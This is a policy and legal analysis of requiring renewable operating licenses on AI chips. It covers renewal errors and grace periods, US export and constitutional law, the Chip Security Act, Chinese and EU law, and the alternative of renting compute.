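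Errors can also affect many chips at once. Nvidia sells licenses for software that lets several virtual machines share a processor, and it warns that a license request fails if the clocks on the customer's machine and the license server differ by more than ten minutes. This commonly happens when one of them fails to adjust for daylight saving time, so a whole data center could fail to renew its licenses on the same night. Machines that shut down improperly can also keep their licenses checked out for seven days, which may leave none for other machines (NVIDIA, 2025).

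An average error rate doesn't show whether mistakes stop chips one at a time or all at once. If 10,000 chips renew weekly, one mistaken refusal per 100,000 renewals might mean that a single chip stops about every ten weeks, or that a rare mistake stops all 10,000 together. Keeping a few spare chips ready solves the first problem but not the second. An authorizer should therefore have software that holds back any unusually large group of refusals until a person confirms them.

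### Keeping chips running during a mistake or outage

A grace period lets a chip keep running after its license should have been renewed. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that uses Nvidia's cloud service runs at full performance for seven days by default after it loses contact with the license server. A machine that has not obtained a license since starting gets only 20 minutes at full performance. Performance then drops to an idle level and returns to full as soon as the machine gets a license.

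A grace period that keeps a chip running after it loses contact with the licensor helps honest customers, but a violator can cut contact on purpose. For enforcement, a seven-day grace period has the same effect as making every license a week longer. The chip also has to record how much of the grace period it has used. If it allowed 20 minutes of unlicensed use after every start, an owner could keep restarting it and never need a license.

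Spare chips don't delay enforcement, as long as each has its own license. At the error rate above, wrongful refusals in a 10,000-chip job would outnumber two spares in only about one renewal round in 6,500. At $30,000 each, the two spares would cost $60,000, compared with $300 million for the other 10,000 chips.

A backup channel, such as a courier, doesn't extend anyone's permission, but the chips need enough stored permission or a long enough grace period to run until the license arrives.

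Emergency renewal covers cases where the key holders are unreachable or an owner disputes a refusal. One holder might be allowed to sign a three-day license alone. The chip should accept only one emergency license after each ordinary one, so that a thief with one key can't keep renewing a license indefinitely.

| Measure | Problem it covers | Enforcement delay it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day grace period | Any late renewal | Up to 3 days |
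| Two spare chips with their own licenses | One or two refusals in a large job | None |
| Courier who takes up to three days | Broken connection | None directly, but chips need 3 days of stored permission or grace |
| One three-day emergency license | Missing key holders or a disputed refusal | Up to 3 days if the owner has broken the rules |

A chip with a new one-week license, a one-week spare license, three days of grace and a three-day emergency license could run for 20 days after the authorizer decided to stop it. Without the spare and emergency licenses, the limit would be ten days. The grace period would still be long enough for the courier, and two spare chips would still handle most clerical errors. However, an outage of more than three days at the authorizer could stop every chip.

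## Requiring licenses and refusing renewals under US law

An American authorizer would need legal power both to require operating licenses and to refuse them. US export law probably already lets the Commerce Department make an operating license a condition of selling an AI chip abroad. Requiring one for chips used inside the United States would almost certainly take a new statute. The Chip Security Act, which Congress may soon pass as part of its annual defense bill, covers only chips abroad and aims to track them rather than stop them from operating, so it would not authorize such a requirement.

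The law on refused renewals is less certain. Some rules are settled, but others come from cases about wind farms, racehorses and toner cartridges, and courts may or may not extend those rules to chips.

### Conditions on sales abroad

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the government power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of controlled items. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or purpose within one country. The Commerce Department has settled authority to require a license for any of these, attach conditions to it, and suspend or revoke it.

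BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, already imposes some conditions that last after delivery. In 2024 it created an authorization for trusted foreign data centers, which can receive chips without a separate export license for each shipment if they accept on-site reviews and file reports. Export rules also affect chip design. Nvidia, for example, made slower chips for China to stay under performance limits. A rule that allowed a chip to go to Malaysia only with a license lock would both affect the chip's design and impose a condition that lasts after delivery, and nothing in the 2018 act appears to forbid it.

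Whether BIS could control each renewal is less clear, because running a chip for the same purpose in the same building is not an export, a reexport or a transfer. If someone diverted the chip illegally, the regulations already forbid anyone who knows this from using or servicing it. But that rule doesn't cover an owner who received the chip lawfully and later refuses an inspection.

A December 2024 clarification from BIS may fill the gap. It confirmed that export controls cover software keys that let a customer use particular hardware or that renew permission to use it. An operating license fits that description closely. If it counts as such a key, each renewal sent to Malaysia is itself an export, and BIS could restrict the sender, usually an American company, without enforcing a rule against the foreign owner. This looks like the best basis in existing law for refusing renewals. It is unclear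 whether courts would let BIS use a rule about keys to stop a chip from operating after lawfully allowing its export.

The Commerce Department is also trying to control who uses chips remotely. In 2009, BIS advised that renting computing power to a foreign customer was not in itself an export. *Trump Admin Moves to Strangle China's Remote Access to American AI Chips* (Wright, 2026) reports that the department announced rules on November 16 to stop companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips in other countries' data centers. A license condition about who may rent a chip would have much the same purpose.

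The 2018 act also forbids Commerce from charging to process an export license application. If each renewal required an application, Commerce might have to pay for the authorizer from its own budget.

### Chips used inside the United States

A company in Texas that trains a model on its own chips is not exporting anything, so the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 doesn't let the Commerce Department require it to hold an operating license. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest, but that leaves out most domestic computing. Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs, which is a much smaller step than stopping a company's computers.

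Courts would probably be skeptical if an agency claimed this power under an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress for agency decisions of vast economic and political significance. Requiring a permit to run the country's AI chips would surely qualify. Congress could almost certainly require one under its power over interstate commerce, subject to constitutional limits on searches, property and procedure.

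Representative Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licenses to operate advanced AI processors, with a check before a chip can connect, according to Newsroom America. If the bill required permission only to join a network, an isolated machine could keep working without permission.

A domestic law would also have to deal with the renewal rule in the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. Under that rule, a business that applies for renewal on time normally keeps its old license until the agency decides. But a chip halts when its allowance reaches zero, even if its owner still has the legal right to run it.

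Congress could exempt operating licenses from the rule, or require the authorizer to send short renewals while an application is pending. Short renewals seem fairer to honest owners, but they would also help violators whenever officials were slow to decide. The same law usually requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem before it withdraws a license, with exceptions for willful violations and urgent threats to public safety.

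### The Chip Security Act

According to FDD Action (2026), which endorses the bill, Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025 with Foster as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes Foster's original plan for rules that would track chips and also prevent improperly licensed ones from starting up, but the act kept only the tracking.

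The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision to the House's defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House passed its defense bill on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026).

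House and Senate leaders then had to agree on a common bill. By November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (The Korea Times, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the common bill. Leaders planned to release its text within days. In early December, the act was therefore close to passage but not yet law, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's version.

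The original Senate bill, published by the U.S. Congress, defined a "chip security mechanism" as any security mechanism that was physical or used software, firmware or hardware. That was broad enough to include a license lock. Huizenga's June text keeps this wording but adds examples:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a trusted company, usually American, that all the chips it controls are accounted for
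- location checks that time a chip's reply to a trusted server
- other methods that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

These are all kinds of verification. An operating license might qualify if its renewal depended on one of them, but the evidence would satisfy the requirement even without the lock.

The duty would fall on companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, not on factories that only make them. Breaching it would count as a violation of the 2018 act, which carries civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value and prison terms for willful offenses. The table shows the deadlines the June text would set if it became law on December 31, 2026.

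| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | 210 days | July 29, 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 27, 2027 |
| Final rule takes effect for chips exported, reexported or transferred abroad | 1 year | December 31, 2027 |
| Commerce completes its first study of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | December 31, 2028 |
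| Commerce may require the mechanisms from that study | 2 more years | December 31, 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this is too slow, and notes that the 2025 bill allowed only 180 days for the main requirement. The June text is also weaker than the March version, which Rehman quotes. The March version required Commerce to secure chips "to the maximum extent practicable" and to require reports of failed checks. Under the June text, Commerce must require no more than it recommends itself, and reports of failed checks are optional.

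The June text doesn't require remote disablement. It states that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's "capability or functionality", such as a kill switch. This wording would cover throttling as well as a full shutdown. But the text doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring such a mechanism, and it preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The later study must also consider ways to prevent unauthorized use.

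A chipmaker fighting a mandatory lock would argue that Congress had considered kill switches and deliberately left them out. Commerce would reply that Congress can decline to require kill switches without banning them. Commerce seems to have the better reading, but its legal case would be stronger if it based a lock on the 2018 act. In the first year it would also have to use techniques that were feasible when the Chip Security Act became law, which would rule out locks that need a new chip design.

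Commerce could waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its other export powers hadn't dealt adequately with competing foreign chips. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

### Industry's objections and Foster's account

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America.

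Foster helped write the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical. But Nvidia now plans to make many foreign customers use tracking software, which is consistent with his account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Foster and Nvidia were discussing tracking, so none of this is evidence that Nvidia could build a secure license lock.

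Trade associations also wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale before the law took effect. The Action Fund replied that nobody could prove this without first deploying the technology. A gradual introduction would resolve much of the disagreement, and the June text allows for one by letting Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that policymakers could later require kill switches as well as tracking, and points to RAND's offline licensing proposal. Foster's plan for 2027 makes that a reasonable prediction. It is less clearly a reason to oppose tracking, since Congress would have to vote again to require licenses for domestic chips.

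### Chips already sold

A company that buys a chip with a lock knows about the restriction, but adding a lock later takes away indefinite use that the buyer already paid for. Huizenga's text would not affect most chips already sold without a lock. It applies when somebody exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so a chip that stayed with the same foreign user for the same purpose would not need a new mechanism, but one resold to another company would.

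To lock the others, the government would have to make the manufacturer write an update and then get owners to install it. The closest dispute over compelled software came in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help investigators unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that the court had no authority to order this and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. The FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, which left both arguments unresolved. A statute specifically authorizing such orders would remove most of the doubt about authority but leave the free speech question open.

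Owners may have agreed to updates when they accepted the software terms, but that agreement may not cover an update that could stop the whole chip. Under the commercial code that nearly every state has adopted, both sides normally have to agree to change a sales contract. A manufacturer could offer something in return for the owner's agreement, such as a longer warranty or faster approval for new chips. If it installed the lock without permission, owners might also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits sending code that intentionally damages a computer without authorization. That claim would be weaker against a manufacturer that only declined to send a renewal.

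Sony's experience with the PlayStation 3 shows the commercial risk. The console originally let owners install another operating system, such as Linux. In 2010, Sony removed the feature in an update, and owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network. Owners sued. A trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived part of it, and Sony settled for $3.75 million in 2018. The settlement set no rule about removing features after a sale, but it suggests that a chipmaker should be careful about advertising full performance if it might later restrict it.

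In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in a toner cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, whether in the United States or abroad. Lexmark had sold some cartridges at a discount on condition that buyers use them once and not resell them. It fitted those cartridges with a microchip that stopped them from working after a refill. Another company bought used cartridges, got around the microchip and resold them.

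Nvidia therefore couldn't use its patents to make a secondhand buyer keep renewing a license. But the Court left Lexmark free to enforce its contracts with its own customers and did not forbid its lock. The case also didn't concern what the government may require. A contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so an authorizer that wants to bind later buyers of a chip needs a regulation.

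The remaining objection is that locking a chip takes the owner's property. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied the clause to movable goods, holding that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it demanded. A license lock leaves the chip in its owner's building, so a court would more likely treat the lock as a limit on use than as a seizure.

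To decide whether a limit on use is a taking, courts consider how much value the owner lost, what the owner reasonably expected when investing, and what kind of action the government took. An owner whose $300 million of chips became permanently useless would have a serious argument on the first two. But the Supreme Court suggested in 1992 that owners of commercial goods should expect new regulation to make those goods worthless at times. A temporary stop would be harder to challenge, since the Court held in 2002 that even a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. These cases are only analogies. An owner could also argue that forcing new code into a chip is a physical intrusion, and it is unclear how courts would treat that argument.

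### Notice, reasons and review

The Constitution's guarantee of due process normally requires the government to give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something valuable. In an urgent case the hearing can come afterward. *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) concerned a trainer whose racehorse failed a drug test. The Supreme Court allowed New York to suspend his license before a hearing but held that he was entitled to a prompt one afterward. A chip that fails a test raises a similar problem, but the losses could be larger. The trainer faced a 15-day suspension, and a data center could lose millions of dollars in that time.

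The government still has a duty to explain decisions it makes on national security grounds. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. By analogy, the operator of a Texas data center should be able to see an inspector's report that some of its chips were missing, but perhaps not the intelligence that prompted the inspection.

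Foreign owners have much weaker rights. Under settled law, foreign companies with no property or presence in the United States can't claim due process there. The company in Malaysia would have to rely mainly on the export regulations, which require BIS to give its reasons, as far as security allows, when it intends to deny an export license application. The applicant has 20 days to reply. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal to a senior Commerce official. The appeal doesn't suspend the denial unless that official agrees.

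The regulations also allow BIS to suspend or revoke an existing export license without notice, so it matters whether a refused renewal counts as denying an application or withdrawing permission already given. Nobody has settled this, and a regulation creating operating licenses should do so explicitly.

Courts could do little for the company. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, so a judge can't review whether the agency acted reasonably, as judges usually can. Huizenga's text applies the same exemption to the Chip Security Act. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, tried this approach after Commerce restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labor. In 2022, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the restriction because Esquel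 was unlikely to win.

An owner may have to disclose commercial secrets to obtain a renewal. The 2018 act generally requires Commerce to keep information from export license applications confidential, though the department can release it in the national interest and committees of Congress can obtain it. Huizenga's text extends this protection to chip tracking. The protection covers only the government's files, so an owner would also need a contract limiting what the manufacturer could do with any records it handled.

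Demanding records inside the United States raises another difficulty. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because owners had no chance to seek neutral review before facing punishment. A chip that stopped when its owner withheld workload certificates would put similar pressure on the owner. Congress might avoid the problem by letting owners challenge a demand for records while their chips kept running.

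### Breaking the lock

The obvious law against breaking a digital lock is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get around a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to sell tools for doing so. The Act doesn't protect hardware as such. Whether it covers a chip's license lock depends on whether the lock controls access to the firmware, which is a copyrighted work, or only to the chip's computing power.

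An earlier Lexmark case suggests that the difference matters. Lexmark used a microchip to make its printers reject rival toner cartridges, and sued a company that sold a substitute microchip. In 2004, an appeals court held that the lock did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who bought the printer could read that software. A defendant could make the same argument about a license lock that left the firmware readable. Encrypting the firmware would strengthen the manufacturer's case against someone who decrypted and altered it, but perhaps not against someone who cut a wire to the meter.

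Courts also disagree about whether the law applies when nobody copies the protected work. One appeals court, in a 2004 case about garage door openers, required a connection to copyright infringement. In 2010 the appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia is based, did not require one. A chipmaker would probably prefer to sue there, though a suit in either court would do little against a laboratory in China.

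A direct ban on tampering would be more dependable than copyright law. Commerce could prohibit bypassing the lock as a condition of the export license and treat a breach as an export violation. Huizenga's text lets Commerce require reports of attempted tampering, which would help it find breaches. The ban should exempt authorized security testing.

### One refusal from decision to remedy

Suppose the export license for the company in Malaysia makes BIS the authorizer for its 10,000 chips, which run on one-week operating licenses with two spares. An inspector asks to see 300 chips, and the company can't find four of them. BIS decides to stop renewing the licenses for all 10,000 chips and sends its reasons that day. In fact, an engineer had moved the four chips to the company's other building and forgotten to update the register.

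If BIS treats the refusal as a denied application, the company has until day 20 to reply. Its chips may stop before then, because two spares guarantee only 14 days of operation, and all the chips will have stopped by day 21. The denial doesn't become final until day 45, so the chips could be idle for 24 to 31 days before then. At $2 an hour per chip, that would cost $11.5 million to $14.9 million.

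BIS could avoid this by renewing the licenses until the denial was final. But a real smuggler with a full reserve could then run its chips until day 66. Shortening the procedure would be better. If the company had seven days to reply and BIS had to decide by day 14, no chip would stop before the decision. BIS could also refuse renewals only for the four missing chips while it investigated the rest.

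In this case the company finds the four chips on day 30 and shows them to the inspector. BIS approves the renewals, and the chips start again as soon as the new licenses arrive. That is probably the only remedy the company will get.

Under settled law, the company can't sue the US government for negligence, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, even when the mistake happened in Washington. A claim for taken property would probably fail too. In 2008, a federal appeals court rejected such a claim from a woman in Uzbekistan who said that local authorities had destroyed her cafeteria at the US embassy's request, because she had no substantial connection to the United States. The company might have a better argument if it owned property there.

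The manufacturer is also unlikely to have to pay. The commercial code excuses a seller that fails to deliver goods because it obeyed a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. This rule would apply to an operating license only by analogy, but a careful manufacturer would put the same protection in its contract. The manufacturer would be more likely to have to pay if BIS had approved a renewal and the manufacturer had lost the file. In *The Internet of Torts* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof argues that existing law often protects companies that disable customers' devices remotely, and that courts should hold them responsible for more of the foreseeable harm.

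An owner in Texas would have more options if Congress had required operating licenses at home and had not limited court review.

| What the Texas owner could seek | Likely result | State of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Notice, reasons and a prompt hearing | The owner should get all of these | Settled in principle, but how prompt the hearing must be is open |
| A court order to renew | Possible if the refusal was unreasonable, and a judge could act before the case ended | Settled for ordinary federal licenses |
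| Payment for taken property | Unlikely for a stop of a few weeks, stronger if chips sold without a lock stopped for good | Analogy |
| Damages for the agency's negligence | Unlikely, because the government is immune for most policy judgments | Mostly settled, but less clear for a clerical error |
| Damages from the manufacturer | Depends on the contract and on who made the mistake | Open |

Even the Texas owner could therefore win back its licenses and still bear the loss. Congress could change this by making the authorizer compensate owners for mistaken stops, which would also give the authorizer a reason to correct its mistakes quickly. At $2 per chip per hour, compensation for stopping 10,000 chips for a day would be $480,000.

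## Selling licensed chips to other countries

A foreign owner whose chips stop by mistake can expect little help from American courts, so buyers have to weigh the risk of being refused a license before they buy. Suppose a hospital group in Germany owns 200 chips that help doctors read scans, and an American regulator signs their one-week operating licenses. If the regulator stops renewing them during a trade dispute between the two countries, the current license and two spares will keep the chips running for at most 21 days, even though the hospitals have broken no rule. A bank or a tax office would have the same problem.

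Losing access to new chips is much less sudden than losing licenses for chips already in use. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia stopped shipping its Hopper chips to China in November 2026, although the US government had approved the sales. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) quotes a Chinese technology analyst who estimated that chips already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to 12 months. If those chips had needed weekly licenses, a refusal could have stopped them in three weeks. The authorizer's government might not have to refuse, since the threat alone would give it an advantage in negotiations.

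### Why disclosure doesn't remove the dependence

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes a backdoor as hidden, undocumented access to a system, and a kill switch as a way to turn chips off remotely. By these definitions, an operating license that the seller explains in the contract is not a backdoor. It doesn't let the authorizer read anything on the chip, and CNAS argues that such schemes need neither secret monitoring nor insecure access. But the license is close to a kill switch, because refusing to renew it also turns the chip off, though with a delay of a few days.

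Disclosure helps the buyer because the hospitals' engineers can check what the firmware does and what information leaves the building, and their lawyers can negotiate the grounds for refusing a license. But the hospitals still can't sign their own licenses, so they couldn't prevent a foreign government from stopping their chips.

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company statement from August 2025, rejects both. It compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The comparison also applies to a disclosed license, since a driver who knows about the remote control still can't take it away from the dealer. NVIDIA adds that a built-in switch would attract hackers, and that its processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. The scanner example is less persuasive because CNAS would put licenses mainly on data center chips,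 but a hospital that sends its scans to a data center would still be exposed.

### The H20 dispute

In mid-July 2025, the US government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less advanced chip designed for the Chinese market. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. According to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and unnamed American experts who had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. It did not identify a specific flaw in the H20.

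Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. But by August 12, Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, as Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported.

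Nvidia has since accepted more tracking but not remote shutdown. In December 2025, it introduced the location software that became part of Fleet Intelligence. KrASIA's *Nvidia builds tool to trace chip use* (2025) described the software as optional and open-source. "There is no kill switch," Nvidia told CNBC in a statement carried by Vietnam Star. In its August statement, the company had said that "optional software features, controlled by the user" were different from backdoors. Nvidia now plans to make some foreign cloud companies use the tool, which weakens that defense.

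China has moved further toward its own chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* reports that Beijing told data center operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers. Chinese customers still bought $2.4 billion of Hopper chips in the last quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The halt came while US officials were questioning Nvidia's compliance with export rules, so it is not good evidence that Chinese buyers had lost interest.

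### A licensed chip under Chinese law

China's Cybersecurity Law already forbids malicious programs in network products and requires suppliers to fix security flaws promptly and report them. When the CAC summoned Nvidia, the maximum fine for a supplier that refused to fix a flaw was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. Amendments raised the law's maximum fines in January 2026. A disclosed license is not obviously a malicious program or a flaw, but the regulator would decide.

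Losing customers would cost a chipmaker far more. Under China's cybersecurity review rules, operators of critical infrastructure must request a review before buying products that might affect national security. The reviewers consider whether somebody could illegally control the infrastructure, and whether political or trade disputes could interrupt supply. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China reviewed the American memory chip maker Micron and failed it in less than two months. Some infrastructure operators then had to remove Micron's products, and Geopolitechs reports that other Chinese companies became wary of them. No Chinese regulator has reviewed a chip with an American operating license, but one would very likely fail.

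Chinese law might also restrict sharing the evidence required for renewal. The Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement agency without official approval. BIS investigates export violations, so sending it workload certificates might break this law. It is unclear whether sending only a list of chip identity numbers would. Having the manufacturer collect the evidence might avoid the problem, but probably not if the manufacturer passed everything on to BIS.

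China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids organizations to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese companies, and lets the injured company sue in a Chinese court. In May 2025, China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped enforce US guidance against Huawei's AI chips might be violating the law. If BIS ordered Nvidia to stop renewing a Chinese customer's licenses, the customer could try to sue Nvidia's Chinese subsidiary under it. To avoid that risk, Nvidia would have to break American law by renewing the licenses.

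### A licensed chip under European Union law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most digital products sold in the EU, including chips. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027, and will require manufacturers to protect products against unauthorized access and keep their essential functions available even after an attack. The act doesn't ban operating licenses, but regulators may well ask how a chip would keep working if somebody attacked the authorizer.

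Since September 2026, the act has also required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but only when the attacker acts without the permission of the system's owner. The manufacturer would have to report a flaw in the lock if a stranger used it to shut down the German hospitals' chips, but not if the hospitals used it to unlock their own chips. The act is meant to protect owners, whereas a license lock is also meant to withstand possible attacks by the owner.

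Buyers also have duties. The NIS2 Directive requires hospitals, energy companies and other important organizations to manage security risks from their suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, banks need a plan for leaving any outside technology service that supports a critical function. A bank can't switch a licensed chip to another authorizer the way it can switch cloud providers, so its exit plan would probably need access to computers without the lock. However, regulators have not said how the act would apply to operating licenses.

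EU data protection law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries. A renewal request with only an identity number and a nonce contains hardly any personal data. Workload certificates from a hospital might reveal more, so their designers should keep patient information out of them.

The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies from complying with certain foreign laws. It covers US sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not US chip controls. A German distributor could therefore withhold a license because its customer had smuggled chips to China, but not just because the customer served an Iranian bank.

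The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar refusal in 2021, after Telekom Deutschland ended an Iranian bank's phone and internet contracts. It held that the statute can apply even without an order from an American authority, but that courts must consider how much the company would lose by disobeying US sanctions. An authorizer that wants to sell in Europe should therefore keep unrelated American sanctions out of its conditions for renewal.

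The EU could add chip controls to the list. It could also use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows trade countermeasures against a government that uses trade restrictions to force a change in policy. Either step would require a new political decision, so these are risks for a seller rather than existing duties.

### Whether a lock would gain or lose sales

Advocates argue that a government could safely allow more exports if it could later stop the chips from working. In 2024, CNAS suggested promising chipmakers easier access to foreign markets, perhaps including lower-risk customers in China, if they built in specified security features. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would exclude China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the features (*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, rebuilding.tech).

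Burga's proposal concerned an exception that let a company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100s a year without an export license. In riskier places, such as Malaysia, he would have cut this to 200 unless the chips had certified protections, which could include offline licensing. At his price of $25,000 per chip, certification would have been worth up to

1,500 × $25,000 = $37.5 million

a year for each customer. However, the rules already allowed these sales, so the lock would have preserved a market rather than opened one. The exception was also part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a 2025 regulation that BIS mostly rescinded in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The proposal would now probably need a new exception.

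The November rule also makes a lock more attractive, because most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries now need an export license. Companies with American headquarters can avoid this requirement. The analyst quoted in Global Times said longer approvals could delay data center projects in Southeast Asia and Latin America. At $2 per chip per hour, each 30-day delay to a 10,000-chip project costs its operator $14.4 million in lost rent. An operator might accept a lock to avoid such a delay, much as the firm with a hub in Malaysia was willing to adopt Nvidia's tracking tool to help its customers get chips.

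The defense bill before Congress would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips in China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal. If the bill passes, the ban would also cover chips with locks unless the final text exempts them.

Critics expect locks to drive buyers away. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that even location tracking could help suppliers in Europe and Israel that seem more neutral. It also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because they worried about US control through its software. But rising costs and a wish for independence also influenced them, so it is hard to tell how much the software mattered. The paper does not name a chip that could replace Nvidia's best ones for training.

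CSIS and NVIDIA also cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. The government would have kept a way to unlock users' communications, and CSIS writes that foreign companies responded by advertising more private alternatives. An operating license doesn't expose anyone's data, so the objection is narrower. But in both cases a foreign customer has to trust the US government not to misuse its power.

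The H20 dispute is more recent evidence for the critics, since suspicion of remote control alone was enough to cause trouble. But China had other reasons to discourage purchases, and Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that the AI company DeepSeek was already adapting its software to Chinese chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that refusing to sell also pushes China to develop its own chips, because it creates a shortage of American ones. A lock would therefore probably make only a small difference to China's plans, but it could matter more to a country that hasn't yet chosen a supplier.

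A buyer's choice depends on what a shutdown would cost. Suppose 10,000 licensed chips cost $300 million, and a rival's chips without a lock cost $390 million for the same computing power. If the chance of a political refusal is 2% a year, it is about 10% over five years. The extra $90 million is worth paying only if a refusal would cost the buyer more than about

$90 million / 0.096 ≈ $940 million

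A company that rents out chips would probably accept needing remote permission to run them, but a defense ministry, or a health service that had come to depend on them, might not.

Whether a chipmaker gains from the lock depends on which chips must have it. If the lock opened a market worth $2.4 billion a quarter but also had to go on $40 billion of chips sold elsewhere, losing 6% of those sales would cancel the gain. The chipmaker would therefore prefer to lock only chips that it couldn't otherwise sell, but smugglers would then look for the unlocked ones.

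### Renting computing power instead

A government can keep control of AI chips by letting foreign customers rent them through the cloud. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose this for China in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025). A provider can end access at any time and check customers for military connections. Every renewal is also a chance to negotiate, whereas customers who buy chips replace them only every three or four years. Rented chips don't need tamper-proof locks because customers have no physical access to them.

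| | Chip with an operating license | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chip | The buyer | The cloud provider |
| How soon access can end | When the current and stored licenses run out | At once |
| What could defeat a refusal | Breaking the lock | Renting through a front company |
| Where the customer's data is | In the buyer's building | On the provider's machines |
| Who pays for idle chips after a refusal | The buyer | The provider, until it finds another customer |

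A customer that rents chips is more vulnerable to a sudden shutdown than one that buys them, but has less money at risk. Buying 10,000 chips at $30,000 each costs as much as renting them for almost 21 months at $2 per chip per hour, not counting the owner's electricity and buildings. If access ended after six months, an owner would be left with $300 million of idle chips, while a renter could stop paying and look for another provider. The EU's Data Act gives cloud customers a right to switch.

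The November rule, which took effect on November 19, restricts some renting too. It requires an export license for chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Burga's figures put an H100 at about 15,800 units, so the limit is

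12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

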